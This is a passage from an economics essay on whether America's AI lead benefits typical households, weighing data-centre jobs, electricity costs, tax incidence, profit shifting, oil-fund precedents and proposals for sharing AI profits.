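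Later estimates are much lower. Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre, concluded in 2019 that a new job typically leads to between 0.3 and 0.7 further local jobs. Neil Lee and Stephen Clarke found in the same year that ten new high-technology jobs in a British area created about seven jobs in local services, of which about six went to low-skilled workers. All such studies struggle to isolate cause and effect, because a thriving city attracts both engineers and restaurants, and some of the restaurants might have opened without the engineers.

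Suppose the American lead supports 100,000 jobs at AI companies that would otherwise be abroad. Moretti's figure implies another 500,000 jobs around them, while Bartik and Sotherland's implies 30,000 to 70,000. Even 500,000 jobs is only 0.3% of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States. Moretti's figure also covers jobs in one city rather than the whole country. A waiter who moves from Fresno to San Francisco adds a job in San Francisco but may leave one empty in Fresno.

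Higher rents can use up what local workers gain. Lee and Clarke found that when high-technology industries grew, more low-skilled people had jobs, but their average pay fell because much of the new work was badly paid. The fall was larger after housing costs. Richard Hornbeck and Moretti found that in American cities where factories had become more productive, higher living costs offset most of the rise in renters' earnings, while homeowners gained substantially. For example, if a cleaner who earns $35,000 a year gets a 3% raise, they earn another $1,050 a year, but if their rent of $2,000 a month goes up by 5%, they pay another $1,200 a year.

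### The dispute over data-centre jobs

In September 2026 Paul Krugman argued in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (Krugman 2026) that the AI boom does almost nothing for ordinary Americans. He wrote that corporations had never before spent so much money "to create so few jobs". He noted that employment in the official category that includes data centres has fallen since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and that construction spending by businesses has been flat under Trump. The economics blogger Noah Smith replied a week later in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith 2026). He wrote that the number of construction jobs and their share of all employment have both risen since late 2022, even though the government was deporting many construction workers, and that the trades needed for data centres gained the most jobs.

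*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, estimates that a 200-megawatt data centre campus costs about $8.2 billion. About $2.2 billion of that pays for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. The remaining $5.6 billion buys chips and other computing equipment, most of which, according to Krugman, is imported. So less than a third of the money can pay for American construction work, and some of that share buys machinery such as generators.

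Official statistics suggest that data centres have created construction jobs, as Smith says, but that these jobs explain only part of the rise he describes. According to the Census Bureau, Americans were spending about $40 billion a year on building data centres in mid-2025, roughly $25 billion more than in late 2022. The construction industry as a whole does about $260,000 of work a year for each person it employs, so at that rate the extra $25 billion would support about 100,000 jobs. Construction added between 400,000 and 500,000 jobs over the same period, so most of the growth came from other projects.

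The number of jobs could become much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment in American AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year, which would make it a bigger boom than the railways relative to the economy. If a third goes on buildings and power, over $400 billion a year would support perhaps a million and a half jobs by the same rough method. The construction industry has only about eight million workers now. Electricians could expect large pay rises, but people building houses would have to compete with AI projects to hire them.

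Smith also reports that construction workers' pay has risen faster than prices since the middle of 2022. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison starts when the buying power of American wages in general was at a low point. Inflation peaked at 9% that summer. Construction also employs only about one in 20 American workers.

Few jobs remain once a data centre is finished. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites typical estimates of 50 to 150 permanent workers per campus. Other American workers each use about $700,000 of buildings and equipment on average, so $8.2 billion invested elsewhere would equip more than 11,000 of them. Krugman calculates that, by 2032, the money spent on data centres will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries. He expects this to lower wages rather than put ten million people out of work.

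His figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on wages. At $700,000 of capital each, 160 million workers have about $112 trillion. If data centres took $10.3 trillion of that from other uses, the rest of the economy would have about 9% less capital. In the standard textbook model, where capital earns about a third of income, that would reduce wages by about 3%, or $1,800 a year for a household that earns $60,000. This is close to a worst case because it leaves out any gains in workers' productivity from AI and counts every chip bought since 2025 as still in use in 2032, when most of the early ones will have worn out.

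The estimate depends even more on whether AI investment replaces other investment. *AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) shows that investment in computing equipment and software has risen since the start of 2023 as a share of GDP while all other business investment has fallen. In the 1990s technology boom, other investment rose too, which Krugman attributes mainly to money from abroad. But there were reasons unrelated to AI for other investment to fall after 2023. Many offices had been half empty since the pandemic, and companies were finishing the chip and battery factories they had started with subsidies under President Biden.

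This argument is in tension with a common defence of the boom. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in a March 2026 draft that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all American growth in the last quarter of 2025, and he told Columbia Business School that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". If Krugman is right, much of the money and labour would otherwise have gone into houses and factories, so growth without data centres would have been lower but probably not zero. Krugman's view seems more plausible for the long run, given fairly low unemployment and high inflation, but the economy could not have replaced so much spending in a single quarter.

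### What data centres add to electricity bills

A 200-megawatt data center campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, which would use more electricity than all the homes in the country do now. Whether this raises a family's bill depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has.

Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centres then raise demand by a quarter. If the existing power stations and lines can meet the extra demand, the same $1 billion is spread over 12.5 billion kilowatt-hours and the price falls to 8 cents, ignoring the cost of extra fuel. If the utility needs new power stations and lines that cost $500 million a year, the price rises to 12 cents.

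The estimates differ partly because they describe grids in these different conditions. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported that electricity prices had tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in American states where demand grew more. Many states still had spare capacity in those years. The comparison covers all electricity demand, and companies may have chosen states where they expected power to stay cheap.

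The largest estimate of harm is for PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to promise to be available in a future year. Its independent market monitor recalculated the results of the three auctions covering mid-2025 to mid-2028 without data centres, including unbuilt ones that utilities expected. The total cost fell by $23.1 billion, or 49%. If households pay in proportion to the electricity they use, that is roughly $9 a month for each household. The calculation keeps the same power stations in both cases. Without the prospect of data centres, some owners might have closed old plants, in which case prices would have fallen less.

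Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. JLARC, the state legislature's research commission, reported in 2024 that data centres were then paying their fair share of the grid's costs. Its consultants also modelled the state's grid with and without further growth in data centres. They concluded that growth could add $14 to $37 a month, in today's money, to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, mainly because the state would need many new power stations and transmission lines. The forecast depends heavily on how many data centres companies build.

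### State and local tax exemptions

Many states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. In a state with a 6% sales tax, exempting the $5.6 billion of equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's example would save the company $336 million, or nearly $3.4 million per job if the campus has 100 permanent workers. The company can claim the exemption again when it replaces the chips.

Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to JLARC, or about $280 for every household in the state. The state would not have collected all of that money without the exemption, because some companies would have built elsewhere. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Research by Antonio Gargano and Marco Giacoletti, cited in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, finds that such subsidies influence where companies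 build.

State tax exemptions for data centres look worse for the country as a whole. If Virginia attracts a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Ohio, Virginians may gain, but Americans together get the same data centre and less tax revenue. An exemption adds to the national total only if it keeps a data centre from going abroad.

Local governments often gain more from data centres than states do, because they can tax the property. JLARC found that data centres provided 31% of local revenue in Loudoun County, near Washington, but less than 1% in another locality it studied. Loudoun residents may therefore get better schools or lower tax bills, while people in the next county share the higher cost of power.

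### Interest rates, prices and the risk of a slump

AI companies borrow heavily, and they aren't very sensitive to interest rates because chips lose most of their value within a few years. Rates matter much more for a house that will last 50 years, so when AI companies and home buyers compete for the same savings, home buyers are more likely to give up on borrowing. Krugman thinks the AI boom is the main reason long-term rates have risen recently. Government borrowing must also have contributed, since the federal deficit was about 6% of GDP in 2025, much more than Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 3.63% for AI.

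An increase in the interest rate from 6.5% to 7% adds about $100 to the monthly payment on a new 30-year mortgage of $300,000. Most Americans with mortgages have fixed rates and would pay nothing extra until they moved, and people with savings accounts would earn more interest. The cost would therefore fall mainly on younger families buying a first home.

Everyone pays somewhat more for electronics. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had raised the prices of memory chips and other components, and that AI's effect on prices was large enough to increase overall inflation. Memory chips sell on a world market, so a Canadian buying a laptop pays more too.

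A slump in AI investment would affect households differently. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2020, and expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026. That would exceed the cash their businesses generate, so they increasingly depend on outside lenders. Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, has about $27 billion of debt against $30 billion of assets, and Meta has sold most of the project to investors. If the assets lost a tenth of their value, the owners' stake would be gone, and lenders would bear any further losses.

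On the Brookings podcast *The $10 trillion question*, Van Nieuwerburgh put the debt in such arrangements at about $1.4 trillion. Banks hold roughly half of it, according to 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to say whether this threatens the financial system, and his main complaint is that nobody can see who would bear the losses.

If AI investment ran at 3.6% of GDP and then halved, spending would fall by 1.8% of GDP. Assuming half the money had gone on imports, American producers would lose sales worth about 0.9% of GDP, before any effect from falling share prices or bank losses. For comparison, internet and telecommunications investment collapsed after 2000. The accompanying recession was mild, but unemployment rose from about 4% to just over 6% by mid-2003, and those who lost their jobs included people who had never owned technology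 shares.

Electricity customers could also face higher bills. If a company cancels a data centre after a utility has built power lines for it, the utility still has to pay for the lines, and regulators often let utilities recover such costs from their other customers.

### What would change if the data centres were abroad

Moving the data centres would remove some of these effects, and losing the lead in models would remove others.

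| Effect on American residents | If the data centres were abroad | If the best models were foreign but the data centres stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost through using AI | No change | Little change, perhaps a short delay |
| High pay at AI companies, and local jobs and rents around them | Mostly remain | Mostly disappear |
| Construction work on data centres | Disappears | Remains |
| Higher electricity bills | Mostly disappear | Remain |
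| Property tax from data centres | Disappears | Remains |
| Higher interest rates | Remain if American savings still pay for the data centres | Remain |
| Dearer memory chips | Remain | Remain |
| Losses in an investment slump | Builders escape, but shareholders and lenders don't | Fewer losses on AI companies' shares; the rest remain |

The table omits sales tax exemptions because a state can't tax equipment in another country. If a data centre would otherwise be abroad, the state loses no sales tax by exempting it, although the state may still have to pay for roads and other services.

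Not every data centre could move. Companies can train models far from any customer, but answering users' requests often works better nearby, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. A country that uses AI heavily will therefore probably want some data centres of its own, whoever makes the models. A leading country also bears the burden of the extra capacity needed for training and for serving customers abroad.

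States can also make data centres pay more of their own costs. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a rule requiring big new data centres served by AEP Ohio, a large utility, to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule protects other customers if demand for AI falls, but it doesn't stop a shortage of power stations from raising the price of electricity for everyone on the grid.

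## Can the state tax the gains and pass them on?

Even if most households own few shares in AI companies, the government of a leading country can tax those companies and spend the money on everyone. This is the usual reply to the complaint that a lead mainly benefits shareholders. The approach works only if the owners bear the tax, the companies report their profits at home, and the money reaches ordinary people.

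### Who ends up poorer when a company pays tax

A corporate tax doesn't necessarily fall on shareholders, because companies can pass the cost on to staff or customers. In 1962 the economist Arnold Harberger published an influential model of who bears the tax. In it, corporations pay the tax, other businesses such as farms don't, and the country has a fixed amount of capital.

Suppose all capital earns 10% a year, and the government starts taking a fifth of corporate profits. Investors in corporations now keep 8%, so they move money into untaxed businesses, such as farms, until both kinds of investment earn the same after tax, say 9%. Corporate capital is now scarcer and earns 11.25% before tax. Everyone who owns capital, including farmers who never pay the tax, has lost a tenth of their return. Workers lose little because the capital has stayed in the country.

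The answer reverses if capital can leave. Investors in a small country can still get 10% abroad, so they withdraw money until what remains earns 12.5% before tax and 10% after. Workers, who can't leave as easily, are left with fewer machines, and their wages fall.

American states are a good place to test this because companies can easily move between them. In *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016) doubted that workers bear all of a state's corporate tax. California taxes corporate profits at nearly 10% and neighbouring Nevada doesn't tax them, yet California has one in nine of the country's business establishments. Many technology companies would stay in Silicon Valley if the tax rose a little, because they would earn less anywhere else.

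"Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?" estimates how changes in state tax rates, and in the rules for dividing a company's national profits among states, affected wages, rents and the number of businesses and workers. A 1% cut in local business taxes raised the number of establishments by 3 to 4% over ten years. The paper has no direct measure of profits, so it infers the owners' gain from a model.

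In a comment on the study, Malgouyres, Mayer and Mazet-Sonilhac (2023) pointed out that its model omitted the effect of a tax cut on which companies choose a state. They put the owners' share closer to 25% than to the original 40%. In a reply, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2023) corrected two errors and got similar results, though some became less precise. Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2024) then measured the effect on profits in new ways and raised the owners' share to half.

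German evidence is less encouraging for taxing companies to benefit workers. In *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (2013, final version 2018), Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch studied 6,802 changes in local business tax rates. German municipalities set their own rates but can't change the definition of profit, which makes the effect of the rate unusually easy to isolate. Wages showed no unusual movement before a tax rise and fell behind afterwards. Workers bore about 51% of the tax, and low-skilled, young and female workers lost the most.

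But wages hardly changed in companies that were very large, foreign-owned or operating in several places. The large AI companies fit that description. Fuest and colleagues think such companies are better at moving their profits to avoid the tax, which protects their staff's wages but doesn't help the treasury. Gale and Thorpe (2024) add in *The Incidence and Distributional Effects of the Corporate Income Tax* that German unions are stronger than American ones, and that a company can leave a town more easily than it can leave the United States.

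The best evidence on a national tax comes from the American tax cut of 2017. It lowered the top rate for C corporations from 35% to 21% and gave a smaller cut to the owners of S corporations, another legal type of company. *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2026) compared companies of both types that were similar in size and industry. The C corporations invested more and hired more people, but pay rose only for the highest-paid tenth of their staff.

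| Tax studied | Owners' share | Workers' share | Landowners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American states, 2016 estimate | 40% | 30–35% | 25–30% |
| American states, critics' estimate | About 25% | – | – |
| American states, 2024 estimate | 50% | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| German municipalities | – | 51% | – |
| US federal tax cut of 2017 | 60% | 40%, all to executives and other highly paid staff | – |

The 2017 results don't cover the largest companies or any publicly traded ones, and the data end in 2019. Durante objects in *Don't Ignore the Long Run When Evaluating Corporate Tax Cuts* that two years is too short. The objection is reasonable, because new equipment takes time to raise wages. Durante writes for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower corporate taxes.

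A corporate tax also costs people more than it raises. Kennedy and colleagues estimate that each dollar of revenue lost to a corporate tax cut raised private income by about $1.47, and that 13% of that gain went to the bottom 90% of earners. If a tax increase had the opposite effect, raising $1 would cost the bottom 90% about 19 cents. They would get 90 cents back if the government spent the dollar equally on everyone.

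### Why a tax on rents does less harm

A tax does less harm when it falls on rents than when it falls on the normal return, which is the least that investors need to make a project worthwhile. Suppose a company will build a $100 million data centre only if it can earn $8 million a year after tax. If the data centre would earn exactly $8 million before tax, a 25% tax leaves $6 million and the company doesn't build it. If it would earn $30 million because no rival can match the company's model, the same tax leaves $22.5 million and the company still builds it. The extra $22 million a year is rent, and the government could take much of it without losing the investment.

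Governments can tax rents alone by letting companies deduct investment immediately but not deduct interest. At a 25% rate, the company in this example would save $25 million in tax when it built the data centre, so the treasury would in effect pay a quarter of the cost and receive a quarter of the earnings. If the data centre earned $8 million a year, the treasury would get $2 million, a normal 8% return on its $25 million. If it earned $30 million, the treasury would get $7.5 million.

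Taxing the gains is harder than it sounds, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) acknowledge in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. A large profit may be the reward for a bet that usually fails, so the treasury has to share losses as well as profits. If ten companies each spend $1 billion on a frontier model, and only one succeeds and earns $12 billion, the winner seems to have made $11 billion. An 80% tax on that profit, with no refunds for the losers, would leave the ten companies with $3.2 billion to cover $10 billion of costs, so nobody who expected such a tax would make the bet.

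Shareholders don't bear all of a tax on rents if companies share those rents with their employees. Gale and Thorpe model this for the American tax system, assuming that 60% of taxable corporate profit is rent. In their model, if companies share half of the rent with employees, workers bear about half of the corporate tax instead of a fifth. The tax stays about as progressive because the employees who share in rents are mostly well paid.

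A corporate tax also reaches foreign shareholders. If foreigners own 40% of an American company that earns an extra $100, Americans receive $60 without a tax. With a 21% tax that falls on shareholders, the treasury gets $21 and American shareholders get $47.40, so Americans receive $68.40 in total.

### Which country collects the money

Much of an AI company's profit comes from software and research, and the company has some freedom to choose which subsidiary owns them. Say it sells a subscription in Germany for $100 and the service costs $40 to provide. If the American parent owns the software, the company reports most of the $60 profit in the United States. If an Irish subsidiary bought the rights cheaply, the company reports most of the profit in Ireland, even if nobody there wrote any of the code.

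In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. They compared the ratio of profits to wages at foreign and local companies, and treated most of the difference as shifted profit. In Ireland, foreign companies reported about $8 of profit for every dollar of wages, while local companies reported well under a dollar. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have argued that some of the underlying American statistics count the same profit more than once as it passes through chains of subsidiaries. Some foreign factories in Ireland are also very productive. For both reasons, the true share may be lower, but few economists doubt that profit shifting is large.

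Ireland's GDP grew by about 25% in 2015, largely because multinationals moved intellectual property there. Irish statisticians now publish a modified measure of national income that removes most of the distortion from such moves. In 2024 it was about €320 billion, while GDP was about €560 billion. Ireland's GDP per person is roughly twice the European Union's average, but its household consumption per person is about average.

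Still, Irish residents gain a lot through taxes. Excluding a one-off payment of back taxes from Apple, Ireland collected about €28 billion in corporate tax in 2024, more than €5,000 per resident. The US federal government collected about $1,300 per resident in the 2025 financial year. Ireland has no frontier AI laboratory, but it collects several times as much corporate tax per person as the leading country, and much of it comes from American companies. This wouldn't work for a large country, which could never attract enough foreign profit to matter. Relying on this revenue is also risky, because ten companies pay more than half of the Irish total.

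Governments have tried to limit this competition with Pillar Two, a global minimum tax of 15% on multinationals with revenue above €750 million. The country where a company reports its profits has the first chance to raise the tax to 15%. If it doesn't, the company's home country can collect the difference, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025. The tax has survived, though, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. In January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted a compromise that exempts groups with an American parent from paying the tax to their home country or to third countries. The stated reason is that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to the law firm Mayer Brown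 (2026). The exemption covers financial years starting in 2026 or later, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals from most Pillar Two* (2026).

Ireland can still raise the tax on an American company's subsidiary there to 15%. But if an island doesn't tax an American company, no other country can use those two rules to collect the missing tax. In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges prefer this outcome to abandoning the tax.

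Some tax havens now benefit by charging the minimum tax themselves. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect windfalls from it. The tax makes profit shifting less attractive, but it doesn't send the money to the country where engineers developed the product.

Countries with many customers but few technology companies have tried taxing revenue instead. Since 2020 Britain has charged search engines, social networks and online marketplaces 2% of their revenue from British users, and France charges 3% on similar services. These digital services taxes are hard to avoid, because a company can't easily misreport where its customers live. But a 2% tax on revenue would take 18% of the profit of a company with an 11% profit margin, like Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026. A company making losses would have to pay too.

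Customers may also end up paying. After Britain introduced its tax, Google added 2% to the price of advertisements shown there, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers. Governments designed these taxes before chatbots became popular, so they mostly don't cover paid AI subscriptions. American pressure also limits these taxes. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

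### What AI and cloud companies pay in the United States

The American corporate tax rate is 21%, but the largest AI and cloud companies have recently paid much less. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that supports higher corporate taxes, studied the 2025 annual reports of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla and found that their federal income tax came to 4.9% of about $315 billion in American profits. Meta owed about $2.8 billion on $79 billion, and Amazon about $1.2 billion on nearly $90 billion. At the full rate, the four companies would have owed roughly $51 billion more, or about $390 for each American household.

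Much of the gap comes from the tax law that Congress passed in July 2025. It lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment, including AI chips, in the year they start using it, and restored the same treatment for research done in the United States. Both changes postpone tax instead of cancelling it. A company that spends $10 billion on chips can deduct it all now, but then has nothing left to deduct for those chips in later years.

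The postponement can last a long time when spending keeps growing. If a company spent the same amount every year, after five years its annual deduction would be the same whether it deducted each purchase immediately or spread it evenly over five years. If its spending grew by 50% a year, its annual deduction would be nearly twice as large under immediate deduction. The treasury would collect the postponed tax when spending growth slowed, unless the companies were by then making losses.

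Economists also recommend immediate deduction as part of taxing rents. But American companies can usually deduct interest as well, so a data centre built with borrowed money may receive a subsidy. Nvidia buys far less equipment relative to its profits, because other companies make its chips. In the year to January 2025, it set aside $11.1 billion for taxes worldwide, about 13% of its $84 billion profit.

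Disclosures under new accounting rules show how much tax American companies pay in each country. The FACT Coalition's *New Disclosures Reveal Continued Use of Tax Havens by Major American Corporations* (2026) reports that Meta made substantial payments to Ireland, and that Tesla paid $28 million to the US government in 2025 and $751 million to China. The coalition campaigns against tax avoidance and blames Congress for such results. Tesla has a large factory in China, so it would be expected to pay some tax there.

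The United States also charges a lower tax rate on the profits that depend most on its lead in AI. Since the start of 2026, companies have paid about 14% on qualifying foreign income from intellectual property they hold in the United States. The lower rate encourages them to keep that property, and the tax on its income, in the country. But if Anthropic makes $2.5 billion a year in profit from foreign sales and pays 14%, the treasury gets $350 million, less than $3 per household. It probably gets even less for now, because companies can deduct losses from earlier years.

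Taxes on the people who work at AI companies may bring in more. Staff who receive shares as pay owe federal income tax of up to 37% on them, and Californians owe state tax as well. But founders usually pay no tax on the rise in their shares' value until they sell, and their heirs can avoid tax on gains made during the founder's lifetime.

### What Norway, Britain and Alaska did with oil

Norway and Britain both began producing oil from the North Sea in the 1970s. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%. Since 2022, most of that has been a rent tax of the kind described above, under which companies can deduct investment immediately and the state refunds part of their losses. The state also owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor and has direct stakes in many fields.

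Norway spent its early oil revenue on developing the industry and on public services, and made its first deposit into its state fund only in 1996. The government now puts its net oil revenue into the fund, which invests only abroad. Most parties support the 3% guideline for spending from the fund, so spending doesn't immediately rise with the oil price.

Britain's oil revenue peaked at about £12 billion in the 1984–85 financial year. Margaret Thatcher's government sold the state's oil companies and treated the tax revenue as part of the ordinary budget. The money helped pay for lower income taxes and for benefits during mass unemployment, so British people did receive it. Nobody can say exactly who gained, and little of it remains for later generations. In 2008 John Hawksworth of PwC estimated that Britain would have had a fund worth about £450 billion if it had saved its oil revenue.

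Saving could not have made Britons as rich as Norwegians, because Britain had about 14 times as many people as Norway in the 1980s. Norway's fund is now worth about $420,000 per Norwegian, but the same fund would be worth only about $35,000 per Briton.

Alaska gives some of its oil money directly to residents. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has used the fund to pay almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend, usually $1,000 to $2,000 in recent decades.

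Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before 1982. They found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated that the dividend keeps 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found fewer property crimes in the weeks after the payment, but more incidents involving alcohol and drugs. Overall the evidence is favourable, but it concerns a payment too small to live on.

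The dividend has been less secure than the fund, because the constitution protects only the fund's capital. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor halved the payment in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete with other spending. Knapp, Berman and Guettabi calculated that cutting the dividend would hurt poor families more than any of the tax increases the state was considering, because $1,000 is a much larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich family's.

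Norway already had a competent civil service and strong democratic institutions when it found oil. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik concluded in 2006 that natural resources tend to slow growth in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones. But the Norwegian and British governments could both collect and spend money effectively, so state capacity can't explain the difference between the two countries. Norway's parties chose to save and kept to that choice for decades.

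### Why AI profits are harder to tax than oil

AI profits are harder to tax than oil profits. An oil field can't move, and the state usually owns the oil, so it can refuse a licence to a company that won't pay. Inspectors can also check the company's sales against a published world price. An AI company can transfer its intellectual property to a subsidiary in another country, and inspectors have no market price they can use to check whether the subsidiary paid enough for it.

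Rents from oil can also last for decades, but the best AI model may keep its position for only a few months. Another company may have taken the lead by the time a parliament passes a windfall tax. Data centres are easy to find, but much of what they earn is a normal return on investment rather than rent, and heavy taxes would drive new ones elsewhere.

The leading country has some advantages in taxing its AI companies. These companies depend on researchers and investors who are concentrated around San Francisco, which is also why California can tax technology companies more than Nevada does. American law also makes it hard for a company to escape tax by moving its legal address abroad while keeping the same shareholders. The US government could probably tax its AI companies considerably more without losing them, but not at a rate close to Norway's 78%.

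### Proposals for sharing the gains

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI don't require the country to lead.

| Proposal | What it taxes or buys | Does the country need to lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall tax on AI companies | Rents, if officials can identify them | Mostly yes |
| Shares that companies give to the state | A fraction of all future profits | Mostly yes |
| Public fund that buys shares at the market price | An ordinary investment | No |
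| Tax on consumers' use of AI | Residents' spending | No |
| Tax on AI chips or computing power | Investment in data centres | No, but the data centres must be there |

A public wealth fund is the closest option to Norway's approach. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan one for the United States. But Norway put oil revenue into its fund, while the US government runs a large deficit and would have to borrow or raise taxes. If it bought AI shares at the market price, that price would already include the profits investors expect. The public would gain only if the shares returned more than the government's cost of borrowing.

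Such a fund would still be useful as insurance. Korinek and Lockwood point out that current tax systems rely heavily on wages, so revenue would fall if AI replaced many workers. AI shares would probably then rise, and the fund could make up some of the lost revenue. If AI fell short of investors' expectations, the shares would fall, but people would still be earning wages and paying tax on them.

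Paying every American $1,000 a year, roughly what Alaska pays its residents, would cost the government about $342 billion a year. To cover that by spending 3% of a fund each year, Norway's rate, the government would need a fund of more than $11 trillion, over six times Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading.

The government could instead ask companies for shares in return for help. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised. A free 10% stake in Anthropic would have been worth about $180 billion on that first day, or $1,360 per household. Spending 3% of that stake each year would give each household about $41. A free stake works like a tax on the other shareholders, and companies that expect the government to demand one may invest less.

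Trump also tried to take a share of foreign sales directly. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. This targets income that depends on selling something foreigners can't get elsewhere. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve exports it might otherwise block on security grounds.

Windfall clauses are voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits. A company can agree to one early because it pays nothing unless the profits appear. But a charity or the company's board might spend the money anywhere in the world, and residents of the leading country would have no special claim to it.

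Korinek and Lockwood support taxing the AI services that people buy for themselves, much like any other purchase, with an exemption for businesses. They are much less keen on taxing chips or robots, because such taxes discourage productive investment. They hold this view even if machines do most of the work, as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. A tax on consumers' AI use would raise little today. A 10% tax on all consumer spending on AI worldwide would have raised about $1.4 billion in 2025, and American households would have paid part of it.

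Korinek and Lockwood change their advice for a future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn instead of producing things for people. The government would then have to tax that capital directly, and taxing it too heavily now would leave less to tax later. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate is 1 − β, where β is how much people value a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. If people value next year's benefits 4% less than this year's, the rate is 4%. If people are just as patient but less willing to let their consumption vary from year to year, and the capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax, the rate is about 11%.

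Both rates are based on the assumption that the government can still make the owners pay and wants to spend the money on its people. That may be less certain once a state no longer depends on workers.

In *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, Girishankar (2026) puts more weight on helping people earn and own things themselves, through training, support for new businesses and local access to computing power. Any country could do this with imported AI.

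### What a country that doesn't lead can do

A country that imports its AI can tax what its residents spend. The European Union requires foreign companies to charge value-added tax, a broad sales tax, on digital services they sell to European consumers. The tax on AI subscriptions raises little revenue, but if AI makes people richer, they also pay more tax on their other spending.

In the earlier example of Arden and Belmar, AI raised a typical household's income by $3,000 a year in both countries. If a household in Belmar spends all of that on goods whose prices include a 20% sales tax, Belmar's treasury collects $500. Arden can collect the same amount from each of its own households. Its lead added only $20 per household to that, from taxing the profits on sales to Belmar.

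A sales tax takes a larger share of income from poor families, who spend most of what they earn. The government can reverse this by giving some of the money back in equal payments. If one family spends $20,000 a year before tax and another spends $200,000, a 10% tax raises $22,000. If the two families split half of that equally, each gets $5,500, and the poorer family gains $3,500 after its $2,000 in tax.

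A follower can also buy shares in the leader's companies, as Norway has done on a large scale with its oil money. A country without oil money could move part of its pension reserves into a global share fund. Its citizens would gain if AI companies became far more profitable than investors expect, and lose if the boom collapsed.

Poorer countries would find both approaches harder. They have few reserves to invest, and many people there buy from small traders who don't collect sales tax. Their governments could gain more from a better tax office than from a domestic AI laboratory.

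## Does the lead make citizens safer?

An AI lead could protect even households that own no shares and may never see its profits. If the lead keeps hackers out of the power grid, a hospital porter in Ohio gets the same protection from blackouts as Nvidia's chief executive. Economists call this kind of protection a public good, because protecting one resident doesn't leave less for others, and nobody can exclude people who haven't paid. A lead could therefore be worth having even if it adds almost nothing to typical incomes.

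A lead that makes citizens safer could be worth a lot to them even if the danger is small. Suppose a war or a crippling cyberattack would cost a typical household $60,000, and a lead lowers the annual chance of one by half a percentage point. The lead would then be worth $300 a year to that household, twice what a three-month lead was worth in Arden when AI added 1% a year to incomes.

Nobody knows how much a lead lowers the chance of an attack. Strain (2025), in *The Economic Benefits of a Strong US Military*, describes defence spending as a form of insurance and admits that it is hard to put a value on "a major war that never happened".

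### From better models to fewer attacks

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives one of the fullest versions of the security case. Anthropic expects better models to help armed forces find software flaws, choose targets and coordinate drone swarms, and to speed up research on chips and biotechnology. It thinks a government could put a new capability into use "in weeks, not years". In its view, stronger defences would then keep Chinese state hackers out of American networks, and an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression. Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though these policies would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. The economist Jason Furman doubts that most people need the best model, but he told Sweet that in national security "the second best just may not work".

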